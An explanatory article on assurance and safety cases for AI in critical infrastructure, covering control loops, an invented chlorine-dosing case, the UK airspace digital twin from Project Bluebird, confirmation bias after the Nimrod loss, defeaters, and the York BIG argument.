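# Safety assurance for AI in critical infrastructure, across digital, physical and social effects

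## Critical infrastructure, AI and the assurance case

Critical infrastructure means the systems, such as energy, water, transport, communications and health care, whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy or essential services. The companies and public bodies that run these systems now use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, monitor equipment, advise staff and, in some places, operate machinery directly. Safety assurance means giving good grounds for believing that such a system is safe enough to use. Engineers in nuclear power, railways and aviation commonly set out those grounds in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Governments often start instead by classifying what could go wrong across the whole country. The British classification, for example, divides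 AI risks into digital, political and physical. Engineers and governments may therefore record quite different things about the same system.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compare the spread of AI with utilities' move to connect their systems to the internet in the 1990s, which exposed them to cyber threats they still struggle with. They write that a failed model at a bank may produce an unneeded fraud alert, whereas a failed control system at an electric or water utility may cut off the supply. They add that infrastructure and AI depend on each other, because AI needs data centres, which need power, water and telecommunications. This circular dependence already exists, and any list of an AI system's assumptions has to account for it. *Load-Bearing* also forecasts that AI will gradually displace staff,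 which would leave fewer chances for a person to step in.

### The control loop and four places for AI

A utility uses information technology (IT) to handle bills, email and records. Its operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. The draft *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies industrial control systems, building automation and transportation systems as OT, along with devices that control physical access or measure the physical environment.

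Most OT works in loops. Suppose a water works wants 0.8 milligrams of chlorine in each litre of outgoing water. A sensor reads 0.6. A controller subtracts the reading from the target, which engineers call the set-point, and turns the difference of 0.2 into an instruction to an actuator, here a dosing pump, to run a little faster. Then the sensor reads again. In its simplest form the rule is

pump speed = normal speed + gain × (set-point − reading)

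where the gain is a constant that engineers tune. With too high a gain the pump overshoots, and with too low a gain it lags behind the water.

Engineers add a safety trip to processes that can hurt people. The trip has its own sensor and a fixed rule, and it shuts the process down only when the reading goes outside its limits. Its value depends on being independent of the controller, because if the two share a sensor, drift in that sensor disables both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several safeguards fail.

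AI can sit at four places around this loop, each with a different number of barriers between a wrong output and the physical process. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a short concept note that NIST published on 7 April 2026, lists eight examples of AI systems for critical infrastructure. Most of them fit easily into one of the four places, although the note does not sort them by position.

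| Position | What the AI does | Barriers left after a wrong output | Examples from the concept note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Gives a person a forecast, a diagnosis or a recommendation | Operator, controller, trip | Plant monitoring; diagnostic assistants; compliance and risk monitoring |
| Optimisation of set-points | Chooses the target that an ordinary controller then holds | Limits in the controller, trip | Optimisers that alert supervisors when conditions worsen; "digital twins" (live simulations) that manage data centres without overloading local utilities |
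| Direct control | Drives the actuator | Trip | Autonomous robots and vehicles; systems that predict and maintain stability |
| Protection | Decides when to stop or isolate something | None, unless a second protection exists | Agents that respond to cyber incidents |

Two of the placements are debatable. A system for "predicting and maintaining" stability gives advice when it predicts and exercises control when it maintains. The incident-response agent protects a computer network and does not directly control pumps or turbines, but if it cuts off an infected controller, it also cuts off whatever that controller was running. For robots and vehicles, Sheh and Stanley ask for redundant safety systems and deterministic fail-safe controllers, which always give the same output for the same input. None of their examples uses a learned model as the last safeguard for a physical process.

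The table also understates the risk of AI that only gives advice. An operator who accepts every recommendation without checking it has in effect handed over direct control, and the plant drawings will not show the change. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) outline four modes of human oversight for embodied AI, meaning AI in machines that sense and act in the physical world. They match the modes to sectors by task complexity, level of risk and severity of consequences. They worry that AI designed for uncertainty that can be represented statistically handles cascades poorly. A cascade is a failure that spreads from one system to others that depend on it. It may also distract the operator and cut power to the trip within the same hour, so a count of barriers made under normal conditions can be too high.

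The concept note announces a profile that will adapt NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* to critical infrastructure. The framework is a voluntary guide to managing AI risks that dates from January 2023 and is under revision. The profile is meant to direct operators to specific risk-management practices and help them state their requirements to developers and suppliers. Sheh and Stanley list deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the stringent needs of critical infrastructure sectors, and they want the profile to cover old equipment and widely scattered sites. The American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) includes energy, water and transportation among the sectors.

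NIST does not seem to have published a draft of the profile as of early December 2026. Its page for the framework lists only the concept note, and the note's own web page, *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, invites utilities and suppliers to join a community of interest and comment as the work goes on. A draft may appear under an unfamiliar title because, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order directs US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. For now, American operators have a list of desirable features and a promise of guidance. The note calls for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification, but it does not mention assurance cases or explain how an operator should argue from test results that a system is safe enough.

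### Hazard, harm, risk and threat

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard, harm and risk, which people often use interchangeably in ordinary speech. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under foreseeable conditions, such as a tank of drinking water with too little chlorine in it. Harm is the illness, injury or damage itself. If the tank is drained to waste before anyone drinks the water, there was a hazard but no harm. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. Engineers put most of their effort into hazards because these are inside the system, where engineers can detect them and design against them, while harm depends partly on who drinks the water.

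In security, a threat is a person or circumstance that could do damage, often on purpose, such as a dismissed contractor who still has a working password. Safety deals with harm to people, property and the environment, whatever its cause, though safety engineers have traditionally thought first of faults and mistakes. Security deals with deliberate acts, including those that injure nobody, such as the theft of customer records. Records can show how often a valve sticks, but past frequencies are much less useful for predicting attacks, because an attacker picks the moment and studies the safeguards first. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) observes that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate domains despite efforts to integrate them. This separation is awkward for OT, where an attack can cause a hazard.

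### The parts of an assurance case

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) comes from engineers in the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network. It adopts a definition in which an assurance case contains one or more claims about properties of a system, a body of evidence, arguments that link the evidence to the claims, and explicit assumptions. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence might be a test result, an inspection record or a simulation. The argument explains why the evidence bears on the claim, and people writing their first case tend to leave it out. Context specifies the setting and defines the terms used. An assumption is something the writers take as true without proving it. An assurance case is called a safety case when its top claim is that the system is acceptably safe for a given use and environment.

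Writers can set out an assurance case in prose, but cross-references pile up and the argument becomes hard to follow, so many draw it instead. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as the most used graphical notation. A GSN diagram is a tree with the top claim at its root. Each claim, called a goal, is a rectangle. A strategy, the reasoning that breaks a goal into smaller goals, is a parallelogram, and a piece of evidence, called a solution, is a circle at the end of a branch. Arrows with solid heads run from a goal down to whatever supports it, while arrows with hollow heads point to the context and assumptions. A hollow diamond under a goal marks it as undeveloped, meaning that its support has yet to be added.

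A well-organised argument tree can still be wrong. The SCSC engineers call an argument valid if its conclusion would follow from its premises, and a case sound if those premises are also supported. They also warn about bias, since people who set out to support a claim tend to find support for it. Counter-evidence must stay in the case, and the writers must change the argument or weaken the claim to fit it. GSN has an extension for this purpose, with symbols for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Yu and colleagues describe two kinds of defeater. A rebuttal is a supported counter-argument, while an undercutting defeater adds facts that weaken the existing argument.

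### From nuclear sites to oil platforms

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The method suits regulation that sets goals. The state requires the operator to show that the plant is safe, rather than prescribing details such as the thickness of every pipe, and an inspector then looks for faults in the demonstration. Nuclear inspectors in Britain still work this way. Guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, reproduced by the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, describes the safety case as all the documents a designer or licensee uses to demonstrate high standards of nuclear safety and radioactive waste management.

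The offshore oil and gas industry adopted safety cases after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and regulations of 1992 required them to do so. Onshore, regulations of 1996 prohibit a company from conveying gas through the British network until the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, has accepted its safety case. A regulator has therefore been able to reject unconvincing safety arguments in one part of critical infrastructure for three decades.

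A safety case for an air traffic control system may run past 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to earlier work cited by Yu and colleagues. Reviewers, who usually know the system less well than its developers, can end up checking the layout instead of the reasoning. Feakins and colleagues use the established term "paper safety" for the result, a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already believed. They recommend starting the case when design begins and revising it until the system leaves service, so that it can still change decisions. This will be hard for an operator who buys a finished AI model from a supplier.

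### A small case: chlorine at a water works

Chlorine kills microbes in drinking water, but part of every dose disappears in reactions with other matter in the water. Engineers call that part the demand. What remains is the residual:

residual = dose − demand

Demand varies with the river, so operators adjust the dose to match. Disinfection also takes time, so engineers multiply the residual by the minutes of contact. A residual of 0.5 milligrams per litre (mg/l) for 30 minutes gives 15.

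The following example, including all its figures, is invented. A water works must keep the residual between 0.5 and 3 mg/l. Every 15 minutes an AI model, the "adviser", uses the water's flow, temperature, acidity and cloudiness to recommend a dose, which an operator accepts, changes or rejects. A separate trip closes the outlet valve if the residual leaves the permitted range. A safety case for the adviser could look like this.

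| Element | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The adviser is acceptably safe for recommending chlorine doses to trained operators at this works | The four sub-claims below |
| Context | Filtered river water. "Acceptably safe" means that wrong recommendations send water outside the band to customers less than once in 100 years | Licence and design documents |
| Strategy | Argue over each barrier that a wrong dose would have to pass | |
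| Sub-claim 1 | In familiar water, at most one recommendation in 10,000 would put the residual outside the band | Replay of 70,080 past quarter-hours that the developers kept out of training, with two bad recommendations; laboratory tests of recommended doses on water samples |
| Sub-claim 2 | In unfamiliar water the adviser gives no recommendation, and operators dose by the manual procedure | Tests with every input pushed beyond its limits; records of staff drills |
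| Sub-claim 3 | Operators reject at least four in five dangerous recommendations | Simulator trials in which operators rejected 37 of 40 planted errors |
| Sub-claim 4 | The trip fails at most once in 100 demands, whatever dose the operator sets | 312 weekly tests without a failure; drawings that show a separate sensor, wiring and logic |
| Boundary assumption | Electricity reaches the works, from the grid or from the standby generator | None; the case takes it as given |
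| Defeater | Technicians calibrate the trip's sensor and the control sensor with the same test kit | Maintenance log |

The replay has to calculate what the residual would have been, because nobody used the doses that the adviser would have recommended. Suppose the operator dosed 2.6 mg/l one morning and the sensor then read 0.8, so the demand was 1.8. Had the adviser recommended 2.2, the residual would have been about 0.4, and that quarter-hour would count as a bad one. The method is approximate because demand changes somewhat with the dose, so the evidence also includes laboratory tests. Sub-claims 1 and 3 are also more modest than the raw results, because quarter-hours from the same storm resemble one another, which leaves the replay with fewer independent trials than its total suggests, and because 40 planted errors are too few to estimate a rate precisely.

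The top claim holds when the sub-claims are combined. The adviser makes 35,040 recommendations a year, of which at most 3.5 would be dangerous. Operators let through at most a fifth of those, or 0.7 a year. The trip misses one in 100 of the dangerous recommendations that operators let through, which leaves at most 0.007 failures a year, or about one every 143 years.

The estimate of one failure in 143 years holds only if the barriers fail independently, and an error in the shared test kit would break that independence. If the kit reads 0.3 mg/l too high, both sensors show 0.6 mg/l when the true residual is 0.3 mg/l. The product of residual and contact time has then fallen from 15 to 9, but the trip does not activate because 0.6 lies inside the band. The 312 successful tests don't rule out this error, because the technicians used the same kit in them. The trip gives no protection against such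 errors, so the estimate worsens to one failure in about 17 months. It could be worse still, since the operators watch the same false reading. In GSN terms, this is an undercutting defeater, because the evidence for sub-claim 4 remains true but no longer supports the claim. The works could address it by calibrating the trip's sensor with a different kit and checking both kits against an outside laboratory.

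A boundary assumption is a condition outside the system that the assurance case takes as given. For a waterworks, one such assumption is that the grid and the generator will not both fail. If both fail at a works where water flows by gravity, the dosing pump stops, the outlet valve has no power to close, and untreated water flows on to the town. A reviewer may accept the assumption or may demand a valve that springs shut when the power fails, which would bring the problem inside the boundary, where the works can test for it. The assumption depends partly on the grid company, which has no part in the case and may not know that the case exists.

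A risk taxonomy sorts a whole country's risks into classes, or domains, and has no place for a detail such as a test kit. It would probably list the chlorine failure under physical risks, with driverless cars and power stations. That helps a government see which dangers it has overlooked and who should deal with them, but it gives no grounds for believing that any particular water works is safe. An assurance case gives such grounds, but only for one system in one setting. If 200 water works bought the same adviser, each could have a sound assurance case, and none of those cases would have to mention that a single faulty update could mislead all 200 works on the same day.

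## An assurance case for the AI model of British airspace

The chlorine case has tidy figures because they are invented. In January, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out a real case from air traffic control, with gaps they admit, in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*. It concerns a digital twin of en route UK airspace. A digital twin is a computer model that is kept updated with data from the real system it represents. En route airspace is where aircraft fly between the climb out of one airport and the approach to the next.

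### What the twin predicts, and for whom

Project Bluebird built the twin. The project is a partnership between NATS (the UK's main provider of air traffic services), the Alan Turing Institute (a research institute for data science and AI) and the University of Exeter. The twin covers the airspace of the London Area Control Centre, from 19,500 to 66,000 feet. Controllers there give pilots instructions, called clearances, to climb, descend, turn or change speed. They must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. After each clearance, the twin predicts where the aircraft will go, given its type, flight plan and the wind.

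The project also develops AI agents that issue clearances themselves and practise in the twin. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, a companion paper (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026), describes how a user picks one or more sectors of airspace for an agent to control. The twin simulates the aircraft in those sectors and replays recorded traffic everywhere else. The simplest scenarios run up to 200 times faster than real time, which helps because an agent that learns by trial and error needs many thousands of hours of practice.

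The twin does not direct live traffic. The project has gained access to a stream of operational data, but the data flow only into the twin, and the software to handle them is still in development. The team next hopes to run a "live shadow trial", in which an agent would follow real traffic without controlling it. Aerospace America reported plans for a 2026 experiment that would feed an agent real-time data, but the partners do not seem to have published any results. The technology has already affected people through recruitment. In autumn 2025, NATS used a platform derived from it to assess trainee controllers during recruitment (NATS, 2026). The published case covers the training and testing of AI agents, so recruitment would need a separate argument.

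### Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance

Keane and colleagues built their case with Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA), a method with an open-source tool for drawing and sharing the argument. TEA follows Goal Structuring Notation but uses the terms "goal claim" for the top claim and "property claims" for the smaller claims beneath it. Writers also attach a justification to each choice, such as why they picked one statistical measure over another. The method suits researchers who have never written an assurance case, and it can be used for goals other than safety, including fairness and explainability.

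The goal claim is that the twin has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". Accuracy means how closely the twin matches recorded data. Fidelity means how realistically it represents the airspace, including whether anything relevant is missing and whether simulated aircraft obey the laws of physics. Keane and colleagues chose these properties instead of safety because the twin is used for training and development. They add that safety would be critical if anyone used the twin in operations, and would still depend on accuracy and fidelity.

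### From the goal claim to the evidence

The assurance case has four strategies, which follow the data through the system, and each depends on the one before. The first concerns the data, which cover more than 20 million flights since 2016. Radar gives each aircraft's position about every six seconds, and control systems supply the clearances. A common error in these records is to label the instruction "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft descend immediately when the real one waited. The team measures the pilot's delay from the radar track and corrects the label.

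The second strategy concerns the virtual airspace. Replaying recorded flights shows how much accuracy the model loses before it predicts anything. Some of this loss comes from deliberate simplifications. For example, the twin cannot yet represent holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as one to fly at exactly that speed. The twin can also generate artificial traffic with a large language model, for which the team set a pass mark of 100 per cent. In tests with 2 to 30 aircraft, averaged over ten artificial sectors, GPT-5 produced traffic that matched the request on every measure after a feedback loop identified its mistakes. That result covers only scenarios in which no two aircraft come into conflict, and controllers would have to judge more complicated requests by eye.

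The third strategy concerns the predictor, which has to imitate two things. One is the simulator at NATS's training college, where trainees take a course called Basic Training. Pepper and colleagues reran the college's 31 practice exercises, each with 32 recorded runs, and measured how far the positions of the twin's aircraft differed from those in the college's simulator. Instructors had suggested that errors below 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet would hardly affect the conflicts between aircraft. The average error in all 31 exercises was well below both limits. However, the average could be low even if one aircraft was badly simulated, and the framework calls for the largest error along each path.

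The predictor must also imitate real flights. Pepper and colleagues compared the predictor's single best prediction with BADA (Base of Aircraft Data), the industry's standard model, for one week of July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the average error in airspeed was 16.8 knots against BADA's 23.0 (27 per cent lower), and the error in rate of descent was 566 feet per minute against 1,009 (44 per cent lower). But Keane and colleagues say the training data covers July to September 2019, which includes the test week. Unless the team kept that week's flights out of training, the comparison overstates the twin's accuracy.

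The last strategy concerns the agents. Messages between agent and twin should arrive within one radar cycle of about six seconds. Agents must always keep aircraft separated, and on other measures they should match experienced controllers. They must also show their plans in a form that controllers can assess. Pepper and colleagues report two rounds of trials in 2025, in which assessors judged each agent on three 30-minute runs. An agent that follows written rules was unsatisfactory in all four competencies in January. By August it was satisfactory in three, which was not enough to pass.

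### One branch in full: how a Boeing 737 descends

BADA treats a climb or descent as a balance of energy. Without its correction for air temperature, the equation is

rate of climb = f × (thrust − drag) × airspeed ÷ weight

where f is the share of the energy that goes into height rather than speed. In a descent, drag exceeds thrust and the rate is negative. BADA gives each aircraft type fixed parameters, so it draws the same path for every 737-800 that starts down from a given height. Real descents vary, because airlines follow different procedures and controllers do not usually know how heavy an aircraft is.

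The twin keeps the equation but learns the drag from recorded flights:

drag at height h = average drag at h + a₁φ₁(h) + a₂φ₂(h) + …

Each φ is a curve that describes a typical departure from the average, and each a is a weight that sets the curve's strength. The twin handles airspeed in the same way. For every simulated aircraft, it draws a random set of weights from a distribution fitted to past flights, and many draws produce a spread of plausible descents. With all the weights at zero, it gives its single best prediction, which the team compared with BADA.

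The branch of the argument that covers this spread runs as follows.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal claim | The twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses |
| Strategy 3 | Argue over the trajectory predictor |
| Property claim 8 | The predictor represents uncertainty well enough |
| Property claim 8.1.1 | For descending 737-800s, simulated flights vary as real ones do |
| First assumption | Airspeed is a relevant quantity. Justification: the model learns it directly, and it stands in for distance travelled |
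| Second assumption | Two statistical distances are suitable measures. Justification: they pick up different kinds of mismatch |
| Third assumption | There is no fixed threshold for failure. Justification: a suitable one depends on the aircraft type and the data, and BADA cannot serve as a benchmark because it gives only one path |
| Evidence on airspeed | Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance 0.149 to 0.159; Wasserstein distance 2.73 to 4.49 knots |
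| Evidence on rate of descent | 0.145 to 0.149; 180 to 187 feet per minute |
| Evidence on time to the bottom of the descent | 0.158; 31.8 seconds |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. A value of 0.158 means that at some point after the start of descent, the share of simulated aircraft that have finished descending differs from the share of real ones by almost 16 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance is the average shift needed to make the simulated times match the real ones.

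Nobody has decided whether 31.8 seconds is good enough. An aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute covers 1,060 feet in that time, slightly more than the vertical separation standard. This comparison is loose because the figure describes groups of flights, not the error for any single aircraft. Still, it suggests that a tolerance for training agents might not suit a tool that advises controllers. Keane and colleagues say they start by checking whether the distributions look similar and whether a new version improves on the last. For individual flights they specify a stricter test, in which 95 per cent of real values should fall between the predictor's 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. The framework contains no result for that test.

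### From an accurate model to a safe decision

Keane and colleagues call the case a map of the evidence that the team must produce and the thresholds it must meet, and they do not claim to have assured the twin. Pepper and colleagues go further and conclude that the twin is "quantitatively assured". The published numbers do not justify that phrase, since one central branch has no pass mark. They support the narrower conclusion that the twin imitates the college simulator closely on average and probably predicts 737-800 descents better than BADA does. That makes it a reasonable place to develop agents and find their weaknesses.

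A controller who acted on the twin's predictions would need much more assurance. An accurate prediction can still lead to a dangerous clearance if the agent handles it badly, and a rare large error matters more than good average accuracy. Some of the further claims below come from Keane and colleagues, while those about controllers and independent protection follow from the control loop described earlier.

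- The predictor's largest errors stay within limits chosen for operational use. Keane and colleagues suggest replacing averages with extreme values and searching for the ways in which the system fails.
- The twin works on live data, with forecast winds instead of corrected historical ones, and it warns users when data arrive late or traffic falls outside the conditions it knows.
- The twin and a particular agent are safe together. Keane and colleagues assume for now that one can assess them separately, but they accept that the combination may behave in unexpected ways.
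- The system copes with radio failures, cabin decompressions and other emergencies, which the team still has to set up by hand.
- Controllers notice bad advice in time to reject it.
- If an agent issues clearances directly, an independent safeguard still keeps aircraft apart.

The case also leaves out security, which an operational system fed by live data could hardly do.

The Civil Aviation Authority has not yet turned such claims into specific requirements. In *Enabling Safe AI-Driven Innovation in UK Aviation* (2026), a letter to ministers dated 9 February, its chair explains that existing rules apply to AI and that the authority regulates by outcome. He promises initial guidance early in 2027. Keane and colleagues rely mainly on draft guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which they expect the British guidance to resemble. Under the European draft, developers should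 show that their data are complete and representative, keep training and test data separate, report uncertainty and give explanations that suit the user. Keane and colleagues add that both the European agency and its American counterpart regard learning during operation as incompatible with current certification. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, also expects significant difficulty in certifying adaptive systems that perform safety functions.

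### The objection from confirmation bias

Six of the seven people who wrote the framework also co-wrote the paper that describes the twin. Their knowledge of the system is an advantage, but they also have reasons to want it to succeed. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made the best-known objection to safety cases on these grounds. She argues that confirmation bias, which the SCSC engineers also warn about, leads people writing a safety case to overlook or explain away signs that the system is unsafe. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) traces the objection to *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011).

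The loss of a British military aircraft shows what this can lead to. On 2 September 2006 the Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft. In *The Nimrod Review*, the report of the official inquiry, Haddon-Cave (2009) found the safety case "riddled with errors" and wrote that it "missed the key dangers". According to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, it cost more than £400,000 over nearly four years, and the underlying reason for its failings was a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

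*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, reports that 40 per cent of the risks in the Nimrod safety case, including the fatal one, had not been properly closed or mitigated. The case also did not address the lack of fire suppression in the bay where the fire started. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft took no part in writing it, and few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave called such cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" and warned that a large goal-structured diagram can mislead in the same way. He recommended keeping the method but bringing the work in-house, shortening the documents and renaming them "risk cases". According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry later rejected risk cases.

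Some of the criticism goes too far. Leveson also wrote that certain industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, which *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls a bold statement. Drilling at sea is dangerous under any form of regulation, so comparing industries cannot isolate the effect of the safety case. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, reject the premise that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept confirmation bias as a credible risk. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case free of this bias.

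The airspace case is exposed to this risk where it has no threshold, because almost any result can be read as support if none would count as failure. Recording the missing threshold as an assumption was good practice, since a reviewer can find it there.

### Defeaters and independent challenge

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in response that authors actively search for defeaters and build counterclaims, and even whole "countercases", against their own argument. They also want authors to record how each doubt was resolved, so that reviewers don't have to start again. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists undermining defeaters, which give reasons to distrust the evidence itself, alongside the rebutting and undercutting defeaters described earlier.

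Defeaters are easy to write for the 737 branch, although Keane and colleagues do not list them among the elements of their TEA case. A rebutting defeater would be that descents recorded in 2026 fall outside the simulated spread. An undermining defeater would be that the test flights come from a single summer. An undercutting defeater would be that the twin could reproduce the overall spread and still be wrong about which aircraft will descend slowly.

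Assurance 2.0 also uses confirmation measures, which estimate how strongly evidence supports a claim. One common form compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. This is a useful check on the comparison with BADA, because a twin that was unfit for training agents might well beat BADA too. The result therefore does little to distinguish a fit twin from an unfit one.

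There is little evidence that the reply works. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a case about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks. The method allows a doubt to be defeated, mitigated or accepted as residual. For the sake of the exercise, the paper assumed that one remaining doubt was minor, which meant the doubt could be ignored when weighing the evidence. The method sets no thresholds of its own, so bias can return when somebody decides what counts as minor. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make a case look more rigorous than it is, and asks authors to justify every defeater they dismiss.

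*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) reviews 171 defeaters that an AI system generated for two industrial cases, a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Reviewers checked whether each defeater identified a flaw, its location and a reason. This check can show that a doubt is well formed, but not that recording it improved safety. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study, found little evidence that any proposed way of calculating confidence would give practitioners trustworthy results, because proponents usually offer a worked example instead of a controlled experiment. No controlled trial seems to have tested whether teams that use defeaters find more real hazards than teams that do not.

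Independent challenge also has a mixed record. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and the fire risk was still missed. In a post to an engineers' mailing list, Leveson (2014) argued that review cannot make up for engineers lacking the techniques to find out whether the system has met its goals. This applies directly to the twin, because an outside reviewer could question the 31.8 seconds but could not settle the matter until somebody worked out how large an error an agent can learn from without picking up unsafe habits. Keane and colleagues planned a workshop for March 2026 with regulators and specialists in validating digital twins, who would be well placed to press for that answer.

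## The BIG argument, which puts social effects into a safety case

The airspace case concerns how closely a model matches real flights, not who would gain or who would bear the risk if controllers relied on it. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) at the University of York argue that a safety case should cover those questions too. They connect claims about people, such as fair treatment, to claims about a model's training data. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated argument links ethical and technical claims so that a reader can trace one to the other. A grounded argument follows established safety practice, such as starting from hazards.

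The top-level ethical argument rests on a safety argument for each AI system involved, and each system argument rests on arguments about the models inside that system. All are templates in Goal Structuring Notation, with blanks for the details of a particular case. For most of them, Habli and colleagues reuse methods that York had already developed.

### The ethical argument

The top layer comes from a pattern called Principles-based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE), set out in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022). The pattern starts from the claim that using the system for its intended purpose, in its intended context, will be ethically acceptable. This means that the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it", an idea from the social contract tradition in moral philosophy.

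A claim about justice directly supports the top claim. This claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy fall equitably on everyone affected, taking existing injustices into account. The evidence goes into three tables, for benefits, risks and autonomy, with entries for each affected group. Each benefit needs evidence of how likely it is and how much it matters to the group, and somebody must keep measuring it after the system enters service. Risks need similar evidence of likelihood and severity.

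The writers then check the tables for groups in an unacceptable position, such as people who bear risk and receive no benefit, or very little benefit and no compensation. They also check that the system would not entrench existing inequalities. Finally, a team from several disciplines meets the people affected, or their representatives, and negotiates changes until everyone can endorse the result. Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary driverless taxi service, where the groups in an unacceptable position might include taxi drivers who lose work and pedestrians. *Ethics in conversation* (2023) applies the same pattern to AI voice agents in health care.

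### The system in its setting

The system argument supplies the engineering evidence that entries in the risk table need. Its top claim is that the AI system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. The template follows Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), which *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes as an eight-stage method that engineers repeat as they refine the requirements. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) explains why the setting matters, using the example of a person asked to drive from York to London. The person fills in many details that nobody specified, but the developers of an autonomous system hand those decisions to a machine that lacks the person's grasp of context.

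The writers of the case argue that the system is safe within its planned operating conditions and stays safe when it leaves them. They list hazardous scenarios and write requirements to control each one. For example, Habli and colleagues quote requirements that a wildfire-detection satellite identify 95 per cent of the active fires it photographs and raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. Evidence at this level covers backup components, human oversight and monitors that switch to a conventional program when the AI performs badly. These monitors are hard to build because there is often no correct answer to compare the AI's output with while it is in use. Where the whole argument depends on one point, such as whether the list of hazards is complete, the writers add a separate argument to justify confidence in that point.

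### The learned component

For system requirements allocated to a machine-learned model, the York group uses Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The process produces 34 items of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians. AMLAS provides the system argument with the claim that the model meets its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment.

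Much depends on turning a requirement in ordinary language into one that engineers can test. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that must identify pedestrians in their correct position from 50 metres away. For the model, this means that any box it draws around a pedestrian must be no more than 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would hold the whole person. The developers must then show that their data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate enough to meet this requirement.

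AMLAS covers only the learned component. The acceptable level of risk is set outside AMLAS, and the argument includes an explicit assumption that the system engineers allocated the right requirements. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS requirements always concern the model's performance and robustness. Engineers working on the component will therefore look for unfairness only if someone at a higher level has expressed fairness as a performance requirement.

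### General-purpose models

A large language model has no single purpose, so its developer cannot list the hazards of one setting. Habli and colleagues adapt an argument about capabilities from Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2024). The argument's top claim is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. For each worrying capability, safety-case writers argue either that the model cannot cause such an outcome or that controls reduce the risk. The evidence includes capability tests, independent audits and red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. This evidence supports the system argument directly, or a purpose-specific argument if a developer has adapted the model to one task.

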